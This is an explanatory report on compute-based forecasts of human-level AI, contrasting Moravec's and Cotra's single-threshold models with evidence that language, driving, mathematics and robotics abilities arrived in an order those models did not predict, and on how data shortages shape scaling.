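# Does human-level AI have a single compute threshold? What language arriving before robotics implies for AI timelines

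## What is a single compute threshold for human-level AI?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human beings. One influential kind is based on computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation a machine needs to do what a person does and how fast the available computation is growing, then calculates when there will be enough. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method in the 1990s to predict when humanlike robots would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the same method for the best-known forecast of the early 2020s.

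Forecasts of this kind treat human ability as a single thing with a single compute threshold. Developments since then fit this assumption poorly. Programs that write fluent prose, solve hard mathematics and produce working software arrived before robots that can do any household or factory job, whereas Moravec had expected perception and movement first and abstract reasoning last. If each ability has its own threshold, a single date may hide many years in which machines do some human work superbly and other work hardly at all.

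### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. During training, a program uses a huge stock of examples to adjust the system's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the trained system once takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train.

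Raw compute does not tell the whole story, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less of it. Forecasters fold this algorithmic progress into one figure, effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the standard device, a multiplier that converts training compute into effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

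The multiplier is 1 in whatever base year the forecaster picks. If a laboratory later uses ten times the raw compute with algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the gain from better techniques and data at about threefold a year.

A single-threshold model is a forecast that dates human-level AI to the moment effective compute passes one required level. Its core fits on a line:

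years to wait = log10(required effective compute ÷ present effective compute) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the logarithm gives the number of tenfold increases still needed, and the division converts that number into years.

Suppose the starting point is 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and the requirement is 10^36, the level for full automation in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. The gap is 13 orders of magnitude. For the growth rate there are two candidates, which the blogger Scott Alexander compares in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, which is 0.56 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's data for the years since then imply about 10.7-fold, or 1.03 orders of magnitude. The slower rate gives a wait of 23 years, to 2043, and the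 faster one a wait of about 13, to 2032 or 2033. (Confusingly, 3.6 is also Epoch AI's figure for the growth of raw compute alone; a threefold yearly gain in algorithms supplies the rest of the 10.7.)

Over such a large gap, small disagreements about growth can change the wait by many years. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, gives 2.5-fold a year as the old assumption and about 12-fold as the observed rate. The wait is 33 years at the old rate and 12 years at the observed one.

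The calculation also assumes a constant growth rate, so it leaves out feedback from AI to research. AI systems that speed up the design of chips and algorithms would raise the growth rate and shorten the wait, while shortages of money or electricity would lengthen it.

### From running a brain to training one

The required level of compute is the hard part of the formula to estimate, because nobody has built a human-level AI to measure. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated it from biology. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions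 per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Some supercomputers of the day were already within a factor of a hundred of the estimate. But Moravec argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so the date that mattered was when the hardware would cost about $1,000. He extrapolated that this would happen in the 2020s.

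This is a threshold for running a mind. Moravec knew the software would have to learn, and he pictured factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, that would process training data and copy the results into each machine. But his predicted date didn't account for the compute needed for that learning.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said that older forecasts, which tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, had underestimated the work of finding the brain's program once a computer could run it. With current methods, finding the program means training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore asked how much compute it would take to train a sufficiently capable model with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much.

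Cotra's central estimate for running the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so Cotra allowed the artificial model ten times as much, 10^16. For most of the estimates the cost of training then followed from a product:

training compute = compute per second of experience × length of the effective horizon × number of horizons

The effective horizon is the stretch of experience the system must go through to get one useful lesson. For guessing the next word in a text it is about a second. For a skill whose success shows only in the long run, it could be years. The number of lessons grows with the number of parameters, a relation that Cotra took from experiments on existing systems. Since nobody knew the right horizon, Cotra tried three ranges and set them beside three other comparisons with biology. These are the six "anchors":

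| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Calculation in one brain from birth to about 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, lessons lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting from minutes to over a week | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
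| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting from hours to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Calculation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent went to the possibility that even the evolutionary figure is too low. Combining the mixture with forecasts of price, spending and algorithms gave a median date in the early 2050s.

### A threshold for what?

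Cotra's number estimates the compute needed to train a "transformative model", a single model that would multiply the economy's growth rate by ten if people put copies of it to work everywhere. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and such a model would cut that to two and a half. The model would not have to match a human at everything. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* expresses this target as growth in world output of roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year.

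Cotra thought a model could transform the economy in two main ways. It could take over a wide range of jobs, or it could speed up research on some other powerful technology by much more than ten times. Either seemed to require learning new skills about as efficiently as a person does, which is why Cotra gave long horizons so much weight. Cotra told Filan that a "virtual human" who could do whatever a remote worker does, about as well and as cheaply, would be sufficient, though a transformative model could have gaps in its abilities. Cotra considered a single model for convenience, because it was concrete enough to cost. Cotra said that a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, and that a lack of data or training environments might cause delays after the compute had become affordable.

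Four end points are in play in this literature, and forecasts often slide from one to another.

"Human-level AI" is the loosest term, meaning a machine about as capable as a person in general. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that the term will ever describe anything, because existing systems are already so much better than people at some things and so much worse at others that the two may never be roughly equal. This report uses the term for the general target.

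Full automation of cognitive work is more exact. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can readily perform 100 per cent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many. Full automation of all work also includes physical work, so it needs robots as well as software. Transformative automation, the kind of event Cotra was trying to date, changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effect on output, not by which tasks machines do.

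*Takeoff speeds update* forecasts "full economic automation" by about 2030. In its central scenario, the capability for this is already in place at the end of 2028, but robots are still scarce, and the best-paid work for many people is moving and assembling goods on instructions from AI systems. Such an economy might well be growing explosively, but it would not have automated all work.

### Uncertainty about one threshold, and a spread of thresholds

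The rows of Cotra's table span 13 orders of magnitude, but they all estimate a single threshold, not different ones. Each is a rival guess about the compute needed for one transformative model, and at most one of them is right.

In one scenario, a single threshold lies at either 10^31 or 10^38 FLOP, and a forecaster gives each an even chance. In another, half of all human tasks become automatable at 10^31 FLOP and half at 10^38, and the forecaster knows this. A chart of the probability that the threshold has been passed in the first scenario would look identical to a chart of the share of tasks that are automatable in the second. But in the first scenario, all tasks become automatable at once, on one of two dates. In the second, the later half become automatable only after compute grows by seven more orders of magnitude, which takes about 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 7 at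 10.7-fold. Better research would narrow the range only in the first scenario, because the forecaster in the second already knows how much compute each half requires.

Cotra ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, and gave less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27, because companies could already afford such training runs, or nearly so, and would have built a transformative model if that much compute were enough. This reasoning is sound if human-level AI has a single threshold, but it isn't evidence against particular tasks having thresholds in those ranges.

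Moravec and Cotra both described a range of compute requirements for different abilities, but set it aside when estimating the date. In Moravec's paper, 1 MIPS is enough for machine vision to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to pick out objects in clutter. Cotra judged that short-horizon models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of the economically valuable work people do. Candidates included customer service, routine programming, and fiddly factory jobs such as tying knots, glueing and folding. Cotra also estimated that a model with one narrower ability, learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, might need 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million at the time. That much compute is less than a millionth of the medium-horizon estimate for a transformative model.

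A single threshold can still make sense as the compute needed for the most demanding task on the list. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary on Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, describes the method this way, as estimating the cost of a brain-sized model that can perform "the hardest tasks humans do". On this reading, the forecast estimates when AI will be able to do the hardest tasks, but not when it will be able to do easier ones. Whether AI's economic effects depend on reaching that threshold is a separate question.

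### The 2026 reassessment

By early 2026, a date in the 2050s looked much too late to most forecasters. Alexander concluded that the large error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, not in the anchors. Cotra assumed about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's data implied about 200 per cent, a tripling each year. Cotra's estimates of spending growth and the price of compute were close.

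The worked example supports this. Changing only the 30 per cent figure to 200 per cent raises the expected growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and shortens the wait from 23 years to 14. All the other corrections together shorten it by only another year and a half.

Cotra had said that this part of the model had received the least research. Her main source was a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed about 44 times less, a halving every 16 months or so. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, but even the unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, was well below threefold. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and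 matching AlexNet was an easy task.

That explanation preserves the anchors but creates a problem for the rest of the framework. If algorithms improve at very different speeds for different tasks, the algorithmic multiplier and effective compute both differ by task. A laboratory could have much more effective compute for writing software than for controlling a robot hand. Cotra had recognized this problem. One reason she gave for assuming slow progress was that a transformative model might need advances on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

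Critics also reply to Alexander, more bluntly, that the method was never sound and that fixing one input does not make it so. Multiplying rough guesses can give a usable estimate. If there are five and each is out by a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be out by a factor of four or five. But each guess must bear some relation to the quantity it estimates, and critics doubt that the anchors do. They most often cite the evolutionary anchor. Cotra reached 10^41 by supposing that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and multiplying by some 10^21 such animals and 10^16 seconds. Critics see no reason why the nervous activity of worms should indicate how much compute it takes to train a machine. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely moves if only the most plausible one remains, a human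 brain with a horizon of hours to days. That is true, but it is no evidence that the remaining anchor is right. Averaging reduces error when several methods measure the same thing independently, but it does not remove a fault they share.

The critics add that training compute does not capture some recent progress. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses compute to run the model rather than to train it. By one rough estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier steps in the series were hundredfold increases. Alexander acknowledges the break in 2024 but thinks it is too small to matter over a dozen orders of magnitude. He is probably right about the predicted date, but the break is a bigger problem for the idea of a threshold, because the same trained model can now fall on either side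 of a task's threshold depending on how long it has to think.

Corrected with Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, which Alexander notes agrees with current expectations. But this is only agreement between forecasts, several of which derive from Cotra's report. Even if human-level AI did arrive in 2030, that would be little evidence about whether a single threshold exists. At 10.7-fold yearly growth, an error of a factor of a thousand in the estimated compute requirement shifts the date by less than three years. If the thresholds for different tasks were spread over a millionfold range, machines would still cross all of them within six years. A forecast that is right to within a few years is therefore consistent with either one threshold or many.

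Errors can also offset each other, because the date depends on the compute requirement relative to how fast compute grows. A requirement of 10^36 with growth of 10.7-fold a year gives the same date as a requirement of 2 × 10^32, the revised figure in *Takeoff speeds update*, with growth of about 5.5-fold, so the date alone can't confirm either estimate. Part of the requirement may also not have been based on measurements of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's objection that Cotra judged how far machine learning lagged behind the brain largely from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of the algorithms. Alexander found the point new and interesting, and had already allowed that the anchors' success might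 be luck.

A long interval between AI gaining one human ability and the next would count against a single threshold. The order in which abilities arrive is better evidence on this than any date for the last of them.

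## In what order were abilities expected, and in what order did they come?

Moravec is the natural forecaster to check because he published a predicted order and kept returning to it from 1991 to 2008. He described which machines would come, what each could do and how much computing power it would need. In 1998 he also pictured the order as a flood rising over a landscape, and the two accounts differ on what comes last.

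### Four generations of robots

The best-known version is Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, which Moravec updated in 2008. He forecast four generations of "universal robots", machines about the size of a person that could do many different jobs. Each generation would have a computer roughly equal to some animal's brain, on the scale he had derived from the retina. He dated the first generation to 2010 and the last to 2040. He gave dates for the two in between in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) and later in *robotics* (Moravec, 2003), an Encyclopædia Britannica article.

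| Generation | Computing power (2008 version) | What it adds | Date given in 1991 | Date given in July 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 20,000 MIPS | Does almost any simple chore it has a program for | 2000–2010 | Around 2020 |
| Mouse-like | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | Within a decade of the first |
| Monkey-like | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in a simulation, learns by imitation | 2020–2030 | By 2040 |
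| Human-like | 100 million MIPS | Abstracts and generalises | 2030–2040 | Before 2050 |

A first-generation, lizard-like robot would vacuum, dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish, but it would cope only with situations its programmers had foreseen. In Moravec's 1991 example, a robot that banged its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff would keep banging it until the owner found it somewhere else to work or the manufacturer fixed the program.

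The mouse-like robot's program would contain alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative would have a numerical weight. A collision would lower the weights of the choices that led to it, and a job done efficiently would raise them. After enough collisions with one hand, the robot would switch to the other. A monkey-like robot would make such mistakes in a simulated kitchen before it handled real food. Its simulation would also cover what objects are for and what people want, so a robot that had put candles on the table could explain that its owner likes candlelit dinners.

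Only the fourth generation of robots would reason abstractly, and engineers would build it by joining "powerful reasoning programs" to the bodies and simulators of the third. In 1991 Moravec expected the conventional AI industry to keep perfecting reasoning in the meantime, and he thought its programs would be "quite superhuman" by the time robots were ready for them. He was therefore not predicting that computers would be unable to reason until 2040.

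Moravec thought the symbols in those programs had no connection to the things they stood for. A diagnosis program of the day might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Even when it worked, as he noted in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), it needed a doctor to observe the patient, enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. He expected the monkey-like robot's simulator to connect symbols to the physical world. He therefore forecast that general reasoning about everyday life would come last and would depend on a robot's experience.

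The predicted dates moved back and forth between 2010 and 2020, but the order of the four generations never changed. The original article, *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999), has the first generation arriving by 2010 with 5,000 MIPS. Slides from October 2000, *Robots* (Moravec, 2000), put universal robots at 2020, and an essay two months later, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), went back to 2010. Both of the 2003 articles give 2020. The 2008 update returns to 2010, by then only two years away, and quadruples the computing requirement to 20,000 MIPS. That date looks like a leftover from the 1999 text, so it would be unfair to give it much weight.

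*Robots, After All* has the most regular timetable. Its four generations of robots require 10,000, 300,000, 10 million and 300 million MIPS, and are due by 2020 and then about 30, 40 and 50 years after publication. Each generation needs about thirty times the computing power of the one before and arrives roughly a decade later, which is the rate of growth if computers double in power every two years. The forecast's pace therefore comes from the growth of computing power, and the comparisons with animals only illustrate it.

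Moravec also expected the first generation of robots to have so much physical work to do that robotics "could begin to overtake pure information technology commercially", a prediction he repeated in almost the same words from 1999 to 2008. He had given a reason in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with critics including the economist Robin Hanson. An ordinary computer always has a person beside it who can enter data and act on the results, so its makers can avoid the hard parts of intelligence, but robot makers cannot. He therefore expected small advances in AI to bring more commercial advantage in robots than in ordinary computers.

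The premise was right, but its effect on the market was the opposite of what was predicted. Customers were willing to do the physical part themselves, so companies could sell AI that only talked and wrote long before anyone could sell a robot that cleaned a bathroom. Robotics has not overtaken information technology.

### The flooded landscape

Moravec's second picture, from his 1998 paper on the computing power of the brain, is a "landscape of human competence" in which the higher the ground, the harder it is for a computer to match people at a task. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, and chess and theorem proving are foothills. The high peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which were so important to survival that evolution had made people very good at them.

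Moravec compared rising computer performance to water flooding a landscape of human abilities. It began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when computers started replacing human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, which included theorem proving and chess. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Moravec wrote that at that rate the water would cover the peaks within another half century.

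Put as a rule, the picture is:

machines can do task *i* once C(t) ≥ h(i)

Here C(t) is the computing power available at time t, and h(i) is the height of task i. This model already has a separate threshold for every task. A single-threshold forecast uses only the highest one and ignores the rest.

Moravec's picture puts all the heights on one scale, so faster growth in computing brings every date forward but cannot change the order. If the water has covered a high place, it must have covered everything lower. If machines master a task he drew as a peak before one he drew as a foothill, then either he misjudged the heights or something other than computing power helps to decide which tasks machines master.

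Hanson raised the second possibility at the time. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition as examples of progress keeping pace with hardware. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they seemed to be limited by processing power. Those researchers had chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to track the hardware.

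Moravec answered that intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of information. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous computer, but held that under the conditions of the time, computing power determined the pace of progress.

Moravec then gave an example in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If their employers dismissed all but ten and spent the savings on supercomputers, the remaining ten would have enough by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. So he recognised a second input, the labour of experiment, which his flood metaphor leaves out.

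### Two pictures with different orders

The sequence of robot generations and the landscape put household chores, theorem proving and conversation about any topic in different orders. In the robot sequence, chores come first, conversation about concrete things arrives with the monkey-like robot, and abstract reasoning comes last. In the landscape, computers master theorem proving first, and the skills needed for chores and conversation are among the last.

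The two can be partly reconciled, because the generations follow only robots as they acquire abilities, while the landscape covers any computer program, including one that does a single thing with symbols people have prepared for it. The 1991 paper contains both ideas. It reports that Carnegie Mellon had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while the robotics of the day could produce only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

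A forecaster in 1998 still had to choose between the generations and the landscape to predict whether a family would first own a machine that could do the housework or one that could help with algebra homework. The generations suggest the housework machine would come first, while the landscape suggests the reverse. Neither suggests that open-ended conversation would come before both. Moravec wrote that machines able to "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" would come when the highest peaks were covered.

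### The actual sequence

When an ability arrived depends on what counts as arriving, so the table below gives two dates for each ability. The first is the date of an early success under narrow or favourable conditions, and the second is when people outside research began to rely on machines for that ability. The rows are in order of the second date.

| Ability | Early, narrow success | Practical use | Position by December 2026 |
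|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | 1954: a driverless cart pulls loads in a South Carolina grocery warehouse | 2010s, for carrying: Amazon installs large fleets of robots that move shelves | Carrying is common; people still do much of the picking |
| Driving | 1995: the Navlab V research vehicle crosses the United States, steering itself over 95% of the way | 2020: Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix | Driverless taxis in 14 cities by September; freeway rides suspended in November |
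| Conversation | 2020: GPT-3 writes fluent passages | 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | In everyday use |
| Programming | 2021: GitHub Copilot completes lines and short functions | 2025: coding agents carry out whole tasks | In routine professional use |
| Research mathematics | 1996: EQP proves the Robbins conjecture | 2026: AI systems solve famous open problems | Solves some leading problems; others remain open |
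| Household chores | 2002: the Roomba vacuums floors | None beyond floors and lawns | Humanoid robots on offer for homes, with people helping remotely |
| Dexterous handling | 1980s: a three-fingered laboratory hand holds bolts and eggs | None for varied objects | 96% success in one factory proof of concept |

The mathematics row has changed fastest. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that month showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. EQP's success had come thirty years earlier, which shows that a label like "theorem proving" covers tasks of very different difficulty. A program could search for one algebraic proof on a computer far weaker than a modern phone, but machines could hold a conversation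 before they could do mathematics across many fields.

### Driverless cars

Driving is the most developed case of a machine doing skilled physical work among people, and most of the current evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its public service reached 14 cities when it began opening to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-October, Waymo said, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, it said it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

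California publishes the most detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day, which was about 50% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter its cars drove 33.3 million miles there and had 201 collisions, or about six per million miles, counting any contact, however minor.

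"Driverless" cars in 2026 still need some help from people. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles and four times per hundred rides. The cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9 per cent of their miles, though this matters more for the company's costs than for the question of ability.

Waymo's cars also have clear limits. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways after they had entered construction zones, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It had already stopped using freeways once that year, for more than two months, before resuming at the end of July.

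Self-driving began on highways. In 1995, Navlab V crossed the United States with a 25-MIPS laptop and handled more than 95 per cent of the driving. Three decades later, a far more capable system is kept off freeways because of how it behaves around roadworks. The date when AI learned to drive could be 1995, 2020 or some time still to come, depending on whether the car may hand over to a human, which roads it must cover and how rarely it must fail.

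### Warehouses, factories and homes

Robots that carry things have been in commercial use for decades. Seegrid, which Moravec co-founded, had sold its first dozen warehouse "tuggers" by late 2007. These machines learned a route after a person walked them through it once, then followed it using cameras. They didn't need the wires under the floor that had made earlier systems expensive and inflexible. Robots that pick up varied objects and put them where they belong have taken much longer.

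The best recent factory result comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Few roboticists would have expected this from a general-purpose model five years earlier.

It is also one failure in every twenty-five attempts. Moravec's 2008 article reports that customers rejected mobile robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot. They forgave a fault only after about six months without one. Dropping a part is less serious than falling downstairs, and a robot can often try again, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable. Still, a machine that fails this often needs either a way to detect and correct its own mistakes or a person close by.

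Robots are further behind in homes. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, and Moravec thought robot vacuum cleaners would gain arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, then develop into the first universal robots, but for two decades they mostly remained vacuum cleaners. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have remote operators guide it through chores it had not learned. Neo's body can do a good deal of housework when an operator controls it, which supports Moravec's repeated point that robots lacked the mind for such work rather than the arms.

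### What each picture got right

Moravec's landscape did better on the broad order. Machines mastered arithmetic, chess and theorem proving before hand-eye coordination, and they still can't do most dexterous work. Its clearest mistake was social interaction, which Moravec placed on a peak. Social interaction includes more than talk, and a chatbot does not have to judge the mood of a room or comfort a child. But conversation on almost any subject is a large part of it, and machines achieved that in 2022, about three years before they could do research mathematics, which was nominally in the foothills. If a single scale of height determined the order, research mathematics should have come first.

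The sequence of robot generations was a worse guide to the order in which abilities arrived, though parts of it hold up within robotics. Robots learned to navigate before they learned to handle objects. The mouse generation was supposed to learn from reward, and the monkey generation to rehearse in simulation. Both methods are now standard ways to train robots, but researchers adopted them before anyone had built the lizard, a robot that people can program for "almost any simple chore".

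Abstract reasoning, which Moravec had assigned to the fourth generation, also arrived early, and without the simulator he thought it needed. Language models acquired a working knowledge of kitchens, illnesses and bicycles largely from text. Engineers are now using that knowledge to improve robots. Google DeepMind, for example, builds its robot models on Gemini, its general-purpose model. An ability Moravec expected only in human-like machines is therefore helping engineers work towards the lizard-like robots he expected first.

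Moravec came closest to predicting the present, in a complaint he made in December 2000. He said computing might soon automate "most of our informational needs," leaving construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people. That describes 2026 quite well, except that some transport is now automated. However, he was thinking of computers built into everyday objects, not machines that write essays, and he expected robots to start closing the gap by 2010.

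### Where "language before robotics" is too coarse

Driving is an exception to the usual summary of the reversal, which is that language came first and robotics is still to come. Waymo's public service in Phoenix began in October 2020, a few months after GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT. But driving spread more slowly. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release, while Waymo took six years to expand from one city to fourteen. Driving and fluent language therefore arrived close together when measured by first public service, but years apart when measured by general availability.

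"Robotics" is also too broad a category. Carrying a pallet, steering a car and folding a shirt are all physical tasks, but machines reached practical use in the first two at least a decade apart and have not reached it in the third. The leading explanation for slow progress in robotics is a shortage of suitable training data, but whatever the cause, it has not affected all physical tasks equally.

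Office work is just as uneven. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects of a kind that clients had paid people to do on a computer, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, gives a success rate of 2.5 per cent for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gives 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The rate rose sharply in about a year, but more than half of the projects still fell below a professional standard, even though none of them requires a robot.

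## How can a shortage of data delay an ability when there is enough compute?

Training an AI model requires data as well as compute. Language models could learn from text that people had already put on the web. A robot needs recordings that pair what its cameras saw with the commands its motors received, and hardly any existed until researchers set out to make them. This could explain why AI became fluent in language before it could do housework, even though the same kinds of chip are used to train for both. The argument can be made precise for language, because researchers have measured how a model's errors depend on its size and the amount of text it is trained on.

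### A floor that compute cannot lower

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The smallest had about 70 million parameters and the largest over 16 billion, and they read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each model the team recorded the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The less probability a model gives to the token that really comes next, the higher its loss. The team then fitted one formula to all the results:

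loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model. B/D^b is the penalty for having finite data, which means the model trains on only a sample of all possible text and for a limited number of steps. Both penalties shrink slowly. For example, ten times as much data cuts the last term roughly in half.

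Training compute is about 6 × N × D. A developer who has plenty of compute but no more text can only spend it on a bigger model. The middle term then heads towards zero while the last one stays put, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^b. With 10^12 tokens this floor is 1.69 + 0.18, or about 1.87. With 10^9 tokens it is 1.69 + 1.24, or 2.93. (Both amounts of text lie somewhat outside the range of the experiments, so these are extrapolations.)

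The gap between 1.87 and 2.93 is larger than it looks. With the same constants, a model with 40 million parameters trained on 10^12 tokens would match an infinitely large model trained on 10^9 tokens. Training the smaller model would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Suppose that some task becomes possible only when the loss falls to 2.0. The formula gives the compute needed for each supply of text:

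| Tokens available | Parameters needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 19 billion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 2 × 10^11 | 1.6 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |
| 10^11 | No number is enough | No amount is enough |

Cutting the data to a fifth multiplies the compute needed by about 17. Below roughly 1.4 × 10^11 tokens, no amount of compute is enough for the task. The task threshold is therefore a curve through combinations of data and compute, and a single-threshold model uses one point on it.

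Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the most efficient way to use more compute is to enlarge the model and the data set in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires about ten times as much data. Anyone who forecasts from compute alone is assuming that this data can be found.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. With the revised values (E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658), the two floors are 1.90 and 2.88, so the correction barely matters here. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice on balancing model size and data still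 holds.

For robots, this is only an illustration, because nobody has fitted a formula that relates hours of robot data to a useful level of skill at housework. A robot's mistakes also change what it sees next, so small errors can build up in a way that a score for single predictions doesn't measure.

### Stretching a fixed supply

The formula assumes that a model sees each token once. A developer who runs out of text can use spare compute to train on the same text again or to have another model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this helps by training models of up to 600 million parameters. A little repetition helps nearly as much as new text, but each further pass helps less, and the total benefit levels off. For a 600-million-parameter model that starts with 20 tokens per parameter, the limit calculated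 from the fitted constants is about five times the original supply. The multiple is smaller for larger models.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) that repeating training data past a certain point harms the model. The model overfits, meaning it memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common.

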